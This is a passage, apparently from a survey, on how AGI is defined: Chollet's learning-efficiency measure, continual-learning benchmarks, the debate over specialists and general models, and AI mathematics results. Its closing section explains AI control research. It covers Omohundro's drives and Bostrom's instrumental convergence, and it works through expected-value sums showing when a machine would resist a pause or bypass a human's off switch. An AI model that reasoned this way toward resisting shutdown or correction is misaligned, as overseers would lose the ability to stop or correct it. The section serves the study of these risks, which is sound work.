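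The slow learner absorbs only 8 bits each time it takes a lesson, so it has to take the whole course ten times. Each lesson contains 80 bits it hasn't learned on the first pass, 72 on the second, and 8 on the last. Its experience is 10 × (80 + 72 + … + 8) = 4,400 bits, so E = 4.4.

Both learners end up equally skilled. If the value and the skill are both set at 1, their scores are:

- fast learner: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5
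- slow learner: 0.5 / (0.2 + 4.4) ≈ 0.11

The developers of a third system write the whole solution into it. It performs just as well with no practice, but it has nothing left to work out, so GD = 0 and its score is 0.

The full definition averages this calculation over the courses a learner might receive, and then over a chosen range of tasks. Averaging over courses lowers the score of a learner that succeeds only sometimes. Chollet would choose tasks that matter to people. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure every agent on one absolute scale, because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. The choice of tasks is therefore open to dispute, as it is for a measure of breadth. His definition is also no easier to compute, since H is the same quantity as K. Chollet offered it as a guide for designing tests, and built the puzzle benchmark ARC to follow it.

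### Whether pretraining counts as practice

A language model has usually been trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. On one view, this makes it an extremely inefficient learner whose skill comes from the amount of data. Chollet's formula penalises it less, because P and E count only information relevant to the task. A model learning a new board game is penalised for each relevant passage it was trained on without learning the content, but not for text about medieval farming.

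One defense of pretraining is that it corresponds to evolution and schooling. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the newborn brain, and an adult who takes a test also has decades of experience. On this view, it is unfair to count all of a model's training but only the learning a person does after the test begins.

Chollet answers the part about evolution by arguing that natural selection passes on information very slowly, and only about features of the world that stay stable for long periods and affect survival. He thinks people are born with a small stock of knowledge, largely shared with other primates, about objects, goals, small numbers and space. Evolution could not have given them anything like the contents of a library. This is a good reason to doubt that pretraining is just a substitute for evolution, but it doesn't address schooling, which does teach people what is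 in books.

The answer also depends on when one starts counting. If the ten lessons in the example had been part of pretraining, and the examiner counted only what happened afterwards, both learners would start with P = 1 and GD = 0, so both would score zero. An employer who wants to know how fast a finished model will learn the company's procedures can reasonably start at the model's release, but a researcher comparing training methods needs to start from random weights.

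Chollet considers it impractical to measure prior knowledge fully, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. His ideal test would use no language or other acquired knowledge. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out most of what people use language models for.

### What efficiency should be counted in

Learning efficiency can also be measured in units other than bits of information, such as time or the number of games played. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours, but it learned slowly relative to the number of games, because in that time it played far more than any person could.

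Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as alternatives to information for measuring efficiency. He prefers information because he thinks it is the most useful for guiding research, and because a learner that needs less of it often saves energy and avoids danger too. The best measure depends on what is scarce. Suppose one system learns a task from 10 examples with $1,000 of computing, and another needs 10,000 examples but only $10 of computing. The second is better if a simulator can produce examples for almost nothing, but the first is better if each example requires treating a patient or crashing a car.

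Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds this dependence into the definition. Anyone who claims that a system is general must specify the tasks, how often each occurs, the measure of success, and a budget for computation, memory, examples, time and tool use. Without these, he argues, the claim is undefined rather than false. Specifying the budget would show when two people who disagree about a system are assuming different ones, though it does not settle which budget to use.

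### Learning that lasts after training

In Chollet's basic set-up, the learner starts afresh on every task, but people carry what they learn from one job to the next. Continual learning is the ability to keep improving with experience without losing earlier knowledge.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) described the models of the time as "frozen" after training, with a kind of amnesia between sessions. Khoja had worked on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which requires long-term memory. A model could keep a long conversation in its input, but Khoja and Hiscott did not think this would work over weeks or months. They expected a solution to need a breakthrough, perhaps one that let models update their weights permanently.

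*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) distinguishes two places where an agent can keep what it learns, the model's weights and the harness. The harness can save past conversations, notes, files and reusable procedures and put them back into the model's input later. By 2026, agents such as OpenAI's Codex used the harness this way. This can count as learning under Chollet's definition, which requires a change in the learner's state but not necessarily in its weights.

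To measure such learning, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once without. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It scores more if it needs fewer queries, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables change and some of its knowledge becomes wrong. The gain is

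(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60 = 25%. The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the input, averaged 25.4% across six subjects. When the same model had to keep its own notes instead, its gain was 18.2%. With GPT-5.4, one dedicated memory system matched the full history's gain of 20.1%, but another gained only 8.6% at more than three times the cost. Agents often failed to correct early mistakes even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

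*Continual Learning Exam* uses longer assignments from 89 professional roles. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass one to unlock the next. Even with feedback and a second attempt, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. These figures don't measure learning alone, because an agent that cannot pass the first level never reaches the other four, even if its memory is good.

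The most recent of these studies found that experience made agents faster but not reliably better. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from problem to problem, while another started afresh. The researchers tracked the quality of each agent's best solution so far and averaged it over the whole period. Over 30 minutes, an agent that goes from 0 to 80 after 3 minutes averages 72, while one that takes 12 minutes averages 48.

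All five agents did better on this measure when they kept their experience, by between 3.0 and 21.3 points. A quarter of the way through, the copies with experience led by an average of 24 points. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with experience. If generality is efficient learning, reaching the same result sooner is an improvement. But part of the early lead may have come from having working code to reuse, and Qin and colleagues ran most of the comparisons only once. Giving agents written lessons from earlier problems changed how they began and searched but did not consistently improve their final results.

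The models in these three studies could not change their weights. Researchers have proposed methods that would allow this, including test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights using the inputs it receives while in use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested something similar in August 2025, according to Khoja and Hiscott. A model that stored its experience this way would not have to reread its notes, but each update could cause catastrophic forgetting. Asawa and colleagues hope to add such methods to their benchmark.

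## The view that no system is general and specialists do better

Some researchers agree that AI should aim for fast learning but deny that this makes a system general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that no intelligence is general, not even human intelligence, and that specialised systems will outperform any system meant to do everything. Their co-authors are Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks.

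### Human abilities as a specialisation

People seem general because an ordinary adult can plan, move around, recognise objects and think abstractly, and because a person can train as a doctor, a plumber or a mathematician. Goldfeder and colleagues call this reasoning circular because its standard of generality is itself based on what people can do.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at what survival required. Walking across a cluttered room feels easier to people than playing chess, but chess has been much easier to program. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is good only by human standards, and writing a program that beats him is no longer difficult. People are also far worse than bats at navigating by echoes. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

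The number of possible tasks supports part of this argument. Suppose a task is to give the right yes-or-no answer to every pattern of 100 switches, each on or off. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, patterns. If the answers follow no rule, writing them down takes about 10³⁰ bits, far more than any brain or computer can store. Nearly all tasks of this kind are random lists of answers, which makes them impossible for any learner, though nobody would want to learn them.

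The chess example is weaker, because Carlsen's inferiority to a computer shows a limit on how well people can do one task, not that they can do only a few. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used almost the same examples to make a different point. He contrasted the superhuman performance of bats, calculators and chess programs in narrow domains with general intelligence.

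### Why limited resources might favour specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argue mainly that limited resources favor specialists. A developer with a fixed amount of energy can give more of it to each task when there are fewer tasks, and with infinitely many, each would get almost nothing. They see the same trade-off in biology, where a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any of them. Tasks can also interfere with one another when they share a network's weights. They expect a system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry to do each task worse than a specialist would.

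This argument depends on each task needing its own share of the effort. Suppose instead that each of ten tasks takes 10 units of training, 8 of which go to learning something they all need, such as how to read English. Ten specialists trained from scratch would need 100 units, while a single system would need 8 + 10 × 2 = 28. If the tasks had nothing in common and interfered with one another, the single system could need more than 100. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, so the disagreement is about how often tasks share one.

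They also reconcile their view with what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, the observation that methods that use more computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. They argue that a system for predicting protein structure would still benefit from concentrating on proteins, even though future developers may need to know less about proteins to build it.

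### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills.

They reject the main definitions of AGI. They consider Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence infeasible because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. They call Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because it treats the limited range of human abilities as general. They say OpenAI's definition is impossible to assess because it would require testing a system on an ever-growing list of jobs. Chollet's definition is the closest to their own, but they object to his use of "general" and to comparing AI specifically with humans.

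SAI has some of the same problems. Nobody can measure how fast a system learns every useful task, so testers still have to choose which tasks to include, and Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave "useful" undefined. Most other researchers would also call a system general if it could learn to beat people at everything people do, so part of the disagreement is about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the word matters because it names the goal of the field, and that the wrong one could lead researchers merely to imitate people.

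They do disagree with the developers of language models on technical grounds. They doubt that a single architecture will be enough, and they favour world models, which predict the consequences of actions and can therefore be used for planning. They also argue that a language model's errors build up as it generates text. If each token has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance that n tokens are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.01, this is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. The calculation assumes that errors are never corrected, whereas current models can correct a mistake later in their reasoning.

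### The no-free-lunch theorems

LeCun also gives a mathematical reason for rejecting generality. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, he said that a completely general intelligence could never exist because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s.

A small example shows how one of these theorems works. A learner has to label three inputs, A, B and C, as "yes" or "no". There are 2³ = 8 possible labellings, and each is equally likely. The learner sees that A and B are both "yes", which leaves two possibilities:

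- A yes, B yes, C yes
- A yes, B yes, C no

These are still equally likely, so a learner is right about C half the time whether it guesses "yes" or "no". A learner that guesses "yes" with probability q is also right half the time, because q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½ = ½. The labels of A and B make no difference. Wolpert proved that, for any number of inputs, every learner gets an average of 50% of the unseen examples right across all yes-or-no problems.

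The result depends on treating all labellings as equally likely. Suppose the world favours simple patterns, so that "all yes" and "all no" each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six labellings have 1/12 each. After seeing two "yes" labels, the probability that C is also "yes" is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4

A learner that expects the pattern to continue is now right 75% of the time in this situation, compared with 25% for one that expects it to break. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves more generally that some learners do better than others on average when simpler problems are given more weight.

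Real problems do seem to tend towards simple patterns. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces some data. At most about one in 500,000 random strings can be shortened by 20 bits in this way. But the researchers compressed the labels in most of the real datasets they tried far more than chance would allow.

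Goldblum and colleagues then took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as pictures, and gave them to networks designed for image recognition. The networks learned to predict new cases even though the tables had no visual structure. They concluded that a learner that can represent many patterns but is biased toward simple ones can succeed in very different subjects.

Taken literally, the theorem counts against specialists as much as general systems. If every assignment of shapes to proteins were equally likely, a protein specialist could learn nothing about unseen proteins either. Specialists succeed because proteins follow regularities, and whether a general system can succeed depends on how many regularities different subjects share. The theorem also concerns learning methods rather than trained networks. A method that works for every subject people care about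 might still work best when developers train a separate network for each, as DeepMind did for each game with AlphaZero.

### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute became public in December 2025, when LeCun said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence".

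Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. By "general" he meant that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He had in mind a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and he considered human brains and AI foundation models approximations of one. Elon Musk sided with him.

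LeCun and Hassabis also drew different lessons from chess. LeCun said that people are terrible at it because they lack the memory and speed to search many possible sequences of moves. Hassabis found it remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues answered that they had not confused the two ideas, because humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, its limited memory, time and attention mean that in practice it can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

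They are right that theoretical capacity is a poor guide to practical ability. In Hassabis's sense, a system can learn French even if it would need a million years to do so. He evidently wants more than this from AGI. Kahn's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026) reports that, a month after the exchange, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities and said that existing models were "nowhere near" it. But the share of all possible problems a system can solve is not a useful measure either, since people, mice and chess programs would all score almost zero.

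### Generality as a matter of degree

In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction, accept that human intelligence isn't universal but argue that some minds and methods are much more general than others. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea's surface. Humans evolved to do neither, but have built machines that fly faster and go deeper.

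Deep Blue could play only chess, while variants of the method behind AlphaGo learned Go, chess and Atari games. The newer method was more general, but it still couldn't drive to a shop and buy milk.

Yudkowsky and Soares judge generality by how much a system can learn rather than how much it knows. In their example, Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the shops and her office, and Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on the routes she knows, but Beth can get to places she has never visited, avoid traffic and even plan the streets of another town. A specialist can therefore do better at its own task and still be less general.

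They admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, and that they cannot measure the range of challenges precisely enough to provide one. But they answer the claim that generality is an illusion with examples in which one system is more general than another without being able to do everything. Beth can be a more general navigator than Alice without knowing every town in the universe.

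### Specialists and general models in mathematics

Whether specialists perform better is partly a question of fact. Both specialist and general systems have attempted problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. Contestants try to solve six problems, worth 7 points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours.

*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reports that two specialised systems solved four problems at that year's contest and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal languages. AlphaProof then searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, while AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. AlphaProof had trained on millions of problems and kept training during the contest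 on variations of the questions. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others.

A year later, an advanced version of DeepMind's general model Gemini solved five problems and scored 35. It read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit. It was not purely general, however. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that DeepMind had trained it further on mathematical proofs and given it a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. An OpenAI model also scored 35, without the internet or other tools, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Gizmodo reported that researchers tested general models then available to the public and none scored more than 13.

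By 2026, public models had overtaken all of these scores. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) describes a test that the company, which makes a coding agent, ran on that year's problems:

| Year | System | Kind | Score out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | specialised | 28 |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | general, with extra mathematical training | 35 |
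| 2025 | OpenAI's unreleased model | general | 35 |
| 2025 | Best public model tested | general | 13 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | general | 42 |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | general | 41 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | general | 30 |

The 2026 scores may be somewhat high because Cline kept each model's best score on each problem from several runs and because other AI models did the grading. The problems also change every year. The table shows that general models passed the 2024 specialists' level within two years, but not that they would beat a specialist built in 2026 with the same resources.

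General models have also solved open research problems. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one had disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the unit-distance problem. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs of dots that can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of dots lie on a flat surface. Erdős proposed that a carefully spaced grid was essentially the best arrangement. The model found a family of arrangements that do better, and mathematicians outside OpenAI checked the proof. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built a proof-search system around it. This is strong evidence against the claim that only a system specialized in mathematics can do original mathematics.

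### Weather, chess and proteins

Weather forecasting relies on specialised models. Google DeepMind, for example, has built one to forecast hurricanes. But forecasters usually compare such models with other forecasting models and with human experts, not with a general AI model given the same weather data. So even a very accurate specialised model would not show that a general model would do worse.

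Protein structure is Goldfeder and colleagues' main example. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the chain. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), Jumper and colleagues reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms in a blind competition, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and an atom is a few ångströms across at most. AlphaFold's rivals were also specialists, so its success shows what concentrated effort can achieve but not how a general model would have done. LeCun told Manyika that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", although he hoped that more generic ones would follow.

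Chess programs play so much better than people that, as LeCun put it, a $30 gadget can beat a person. They also need much less computation to choose a move than a large language model needs to reason about the position. Specialisation has the clearest advantages in tasks like this, because the rules never change, a program can generate unlimited practice games, and knowledge of law or cooking does not help.

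Mathematics is different because its problems come in ordinary language, draw on many subjects and may need methods that no developer anticipated. General models are also useful for tasks too rare to justify training a specialist, such as reorganising one spreadsheet. Specialists therefore lead on stable, valuable tasks with plenty of task-specific data, while general models do better when tasks vary and knowledge from one helps with another.

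### General models that use specialised tools

Many systems combine the general and specialist approaches. AlphaProof was a specialist, but it contained a pretrained language model. DeepMind also fine-tuned Gemini to translate about a million practice problems into Lean. A general model can also use a specialised program. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent in which language models propose proof strategies and Lean checks each step. The agent solved nine open problems posed by Erdős.

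A general model could play excellent chess by sending each position to a chess program and passing on the answer. Someone judging the whole system would call it general and very strong at chess, while someone judging only the model's weights would credit the chess program. Goldfeder and colleagues welcome such combinations as long as engineers design the coordination between the parts.

Specialisation can also occur inside a single model. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion weights but routes each token through only about 13 billion of them, less than 5%. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this kind of routing as an admission that uniform sharing has limits. But DeepSeek trains and distributes V4 Flash as one system that performs many tasks. If every successful general model counts as a collection of specialists, no result could show that specialists do worse.

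LeCun also sees a role for general training. He told Manyika that when a scientist has little experimental data, a generic pretrained model is a good starting point for fine-tuning. The best way to build a specialized model may therefore be to start with a general one.

### A comparison at equal cost

None of these cases compares the two approaches at equal cost, and the answer can depend on how often people will use the system. Suppose a specialist takes $1 million to train and then costs 1 cent per use, while a general model is already available for $1 per use. If both do the task equally well, the total costs over n uses are:

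- specialist: $1,000,000 + $0.01 × n
- general model: $1 × n

The specialist becomes cheaper after about 1.01 million uses. A weather service that runs forecasts all year might pass that point, but a small firm with 10,000 invoices would not. These figures exclude the cost of training the general model, which is reasonable for a customer but not for a researcher comparing how efficiently the two approaches use resources.

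An experiment could test this view by giving two teams the same varied set of tasks and the same total budget for computation, data and staff. One team would spend its whole budget on a single system, and the other would divide its budget among specialists. Researchers would then test both approaches on new examples of every task, with the same budget for each answer. If the specialists won, and their lead grew as the researchers added tasks, Goldfeder and colleagues would have good evidence for their view. A win for the single system would mean that the benefits of sharing outweighed the interference between tasks.

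The specialists would have to start from random weights or count any general pretraining against their budget. Otherwise, the researchers would credit specialisation with knowledge that came from general training. DeepMind's IMPALA experiments were a smaller test of this kind, and the single network outperformed the specialists only on the set of closely related tasks. To test adaptability as well, the researchers could introduce useful new tasks after training and record how much time and money each team needed to exceed human performance.

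## How the aim of general capability shaped concerns about autonomy and control

General systems could also act on the people who run them in ways that narrow systems could not. AlphaGo took in board positions and returned moves, so it had no representation of its operators or its off switch. A system that represents people, computers and money could treat all three as part of the problem it is solving. Researchers developed this argument while the best AI systems were still narrow, and it shaped early technical research on keeping general systems under human control.

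Concern about controlling thinking machines dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing suggested in a radio talk that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, *The Off-Switch Game*, 2016). Much of the later debate was about whether a machine would let people turn it off.

### Omohundro's chess robot

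In March 2008, at the first conference on AGI, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. He said that without very careful design, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources (transcript, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009).

His argument applies to any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Suppose a robot's goal is to win as many games of chess as possible, and it expects to win 10 a day for the next 30 days. If its owner switches it off for good tonight, it will miss out on those 300 wins. A robot that ranks actions by expected wins would therefore put stopping its owner first, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

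The same ranking favours getting more computers and better algorithms if they lead to more wins. It also favours protecting the goal, since a robot that switched to draughts would win fewer chess games. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro doubted that simple barriers would stop them. If developers blocked a robot from changing its own code, for example, it might build a second program to run the improved version.

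The robot in this argument has a narrow goal but broad abilities, since it has to represent the machine it runs on, the switch, and the person about to press it. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Dutch research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objected that a chess program searches only among the moves its developers have defined, so more computing power would never lead it to act outside the game. This is correct for AlphaGo. But the post accepts that a program with options beyond chess could find the tactics Omohundro described, so the disagreement is largely about which kind of program he had in mind.

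### Sub-goals that help with almost any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more careful form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He began by arguing that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A system could therefore be extremely intelligent and still aim only to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom called this claim the orthogonality thesis, and it counters the hope that a very intelligent machine would automatically adopt humane goals.

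His second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some sub-goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five:

- **Self-preservation:** an agent that still exists later can keep working towards its goal.
- **Keeping its present goal:** a future version with another goal would work towards that instead.
- **Better thinking:** improved reasoning and information lead to better decisions.
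- **Better technology:** more efficient methods produce more from the same inputs.
- **More resources:** energy, matter and computers are useful for almost any project.

A modest goal does not necessarily avoid the problem. Bostrom imagined an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. If it is 99% sure that it has succeeded, another check might raise this to 99.9%, and another to 99.99%. The benefit shrinks each time, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has no better option, it will keep checking and acquiring the resources to do so.

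Bostrom also gave reasons why an agent might not pursue these sub-goals. An agent with reliable expert advice may gain little from becoming more intelligent. Rivals may already hold the resources it could use. An agent might even change its final goal so that others could trust its promises. His most extreme conclusion, that an agent would acquire resources without limit, mainly concerns a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition.

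A system's capability affects whether it should resist being paused, because resistance can fail. Suppose the owner wants to pause the chess robot for one day out of the 30. If the robot accepts the pause, it wins 29 × 10 = 290 games. If it resists and succeeds, it wins 300, but if it resists and fails, the owner destroys it and it wins none. With a 5% chance of success, resisting wins an average of only 0.05 × 300 = 15 games. Resisting is better only when the chance of success exceeds 290/300, or about 97%. Two systems with the same goal could therefore behave very differently if one is more capable.

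### What each step requires

The argument combines generality, autonomy and capability, but not every step needs all of them:

| Step | Generality | Autonomy | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding people, computers and money | Needed | Not needed | Helps |
| Pursuing a goal over many steps | Not needed | Needed | Helps |
| Finding useful sub-goals outside the task | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
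| Resisting correction successfully | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Because a system needs autonomy to carry out its plans, some researchers proposed building systems that only give advice.

The argument also holds only if the system chooses actions by their long-term effect on a goal, and that goal gives too little weight to human correction. A general, autonomous and capable system does not necessarily meet both conditions, so researchers looked for designs in which at least one would be false.

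### The 2015 open letter

On 11 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI, announced an open letter on AI research (Galef, 2015). *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) urged researchers to work on making AI beneficial as well as more capable, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 8,000 people signed it, including Omohundro and Bostrom, but also LeCun, Hassabis, Goertzel, Walsh, Norvig, Agüera y Arcas and Jensen Huang, who would later disagree about whether AGI was possible or had already arrived. They could all sign without agreeing about this because the letter did not mention AGI or machines that resist being switched off.

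The accompanying document, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), was more specific. It divided the technical work into four areas:

- **Verification:** does the system meet its formal requirements?
- **Validity:** could it meet them and still behave badly?
- **Security:** can unauthorised people manipulate it?
- **Control:** can people correct it once it is running?

These problems affect narrow systems too. Russell and colleagues illustrated the validity problem with a robot vacuum cleaner whose objective is to collect as much dirt as possible. It can do this by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt, so a clean floor would be a better objective. For the control problem, they discussed how a self-driving car should hand over to a human driver.

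Only the long-term part of the document concerned systems that learn with "human-like breadth" and outperform people at most cognitive tasks. One difficulty it discussed was checking a system that rewrites itself, possibly many times. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents a formal system from proving in the obvious way that a similar system is reliable. An AI that relied on such a proof before replacing itself with an improved version could therefore have difficulty doing so.

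### Accidents and interruptions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) presented AI safety as a set of problems ready for experiments. It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that can arise when developers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process, or make other mistakes in building the system. Its main example was a household cleaning robot, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024).

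Amodei and colleagues doubted that existing precautions would keep working as people used machine learning in "autonomous, open-domain situations". Designers cannot list everything a cleaning robot might find in a home the way they can list every legal move in Go. An autonomous robot could also do damage before anyone noticed its mistake. These problems could arise even if the system were not superintelligent and did not resist correction.

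*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, also appeared in 2016 and dealt with a side effect of stopping a machine while it learns. If people often stop a delivery robot when it goes outdoors, it might learn that going outdoors earns little reward and start avoiding it, even though the interruptions were only a precaution. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the paper shows that some learning methods still find the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, provided that the interruptions are not too frequent.

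These are "off-policy" methods, which can learn about the best action while the machine is doing something else. DQN, the Atari player, used one whose training target included the highest estimated value (Q) of any action in the next situation, whichever action the player then took. A person who took the joystick and made a bad move would not directly lower the estimated value of the action before it. But the result concerns learning, and does not show that a machine able to plan would leave its off switch alone.

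### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied that question with a simple mathematical game between a human and a machine. The machine aims to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know how good its planned action would be. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the machine off.

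Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The human knows which value is correct and stops the action only if it is harmful. Switching off is worth 0. The expected values are:

- act at once: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- switch itself off: 0
- wait for the human: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting is best because the human prevents the loss of 20. If U is the action's value to the human, the advantage of waiting over the machine's next best choice is

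Δ = the smaller of P(U > 0) × (average gain when U > 0) and P(U < 0) × (average loss when U < 0)

In the example, this is the smaller of 9 and 2, so Δ = 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative when the human chooses correctly, and that it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The human's decision gives the machine reliable information without penalty, and such information cannot make a choice worse on average.

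### How the result fails

The result depends on the human being a good judge. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × (−20) × q = 9 − 11q

which is more than 7 only if q is below 2/11, or about 18%. A machine that expected more mistakes than this would do better, by its own estimate, to bypass the human. Sometimes that is right. In an example from the original paper, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

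People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper represents this by setting the probability that the human allows the action at 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means the human judges less accurately. In the example, waiting is worth about 7.9 if β = 5, so the machine should wait, but only about 6.3 if β = 10, so acting at once is better.

The machine also has to be uncertain whether the action is good. If it puts the chance of harm at 1% instead of 10%, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 9.9, so it should wait only if the human is wrong less than about 2% of the time. If it is certain that the action is good, waiting cannot help, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting. An overconfident machine would reason the same way even if the action were harmful.

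For a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve, one formula covers both conditions:

Δ = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here μ is the action's expected value and σ² measures the machine's uncertainty about that value. The number r is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and c is the chance that the human overrules the machine's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the machine is uncertain and the human's choices depend strongly on whether the action is good.

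The argument also assumes that the machine's goal is to benefit the human. For a chess robot that counts only its wins, the owner's decision reveals nothing about the value of the goal, so an off switch works like a random power failure. If the numbers in the example measured progress in chess, and the owner pressed the switch 10% of the time regardless, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. Acting at once would be worth 7, so the robot should not wait. An earlier paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), tried to add a willingness to be switched off to a machine with a given goal. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, it found that the machine could at best become indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

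The machine might also have other ways to learn what is good. It could disable its switch, find out for itself whether the action is worth +10 or −20, and act only if it is worth +10. This is worth 9, as much as waiting for a perfect judge and more than waiting for a fallible one. In their model, the machine has no other source of information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called an important limitation.

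Developers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be less able to choose useful actions. In the team's calculations, this loss of usefulness grew when the machine had more actions to choose from. They concluded that it is probably harder to encourage a machine to accept oversight when its decisions are more complex. General systems usually have more options than narrow ones, so this difficulty is probably greater for them.

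### Why OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous"

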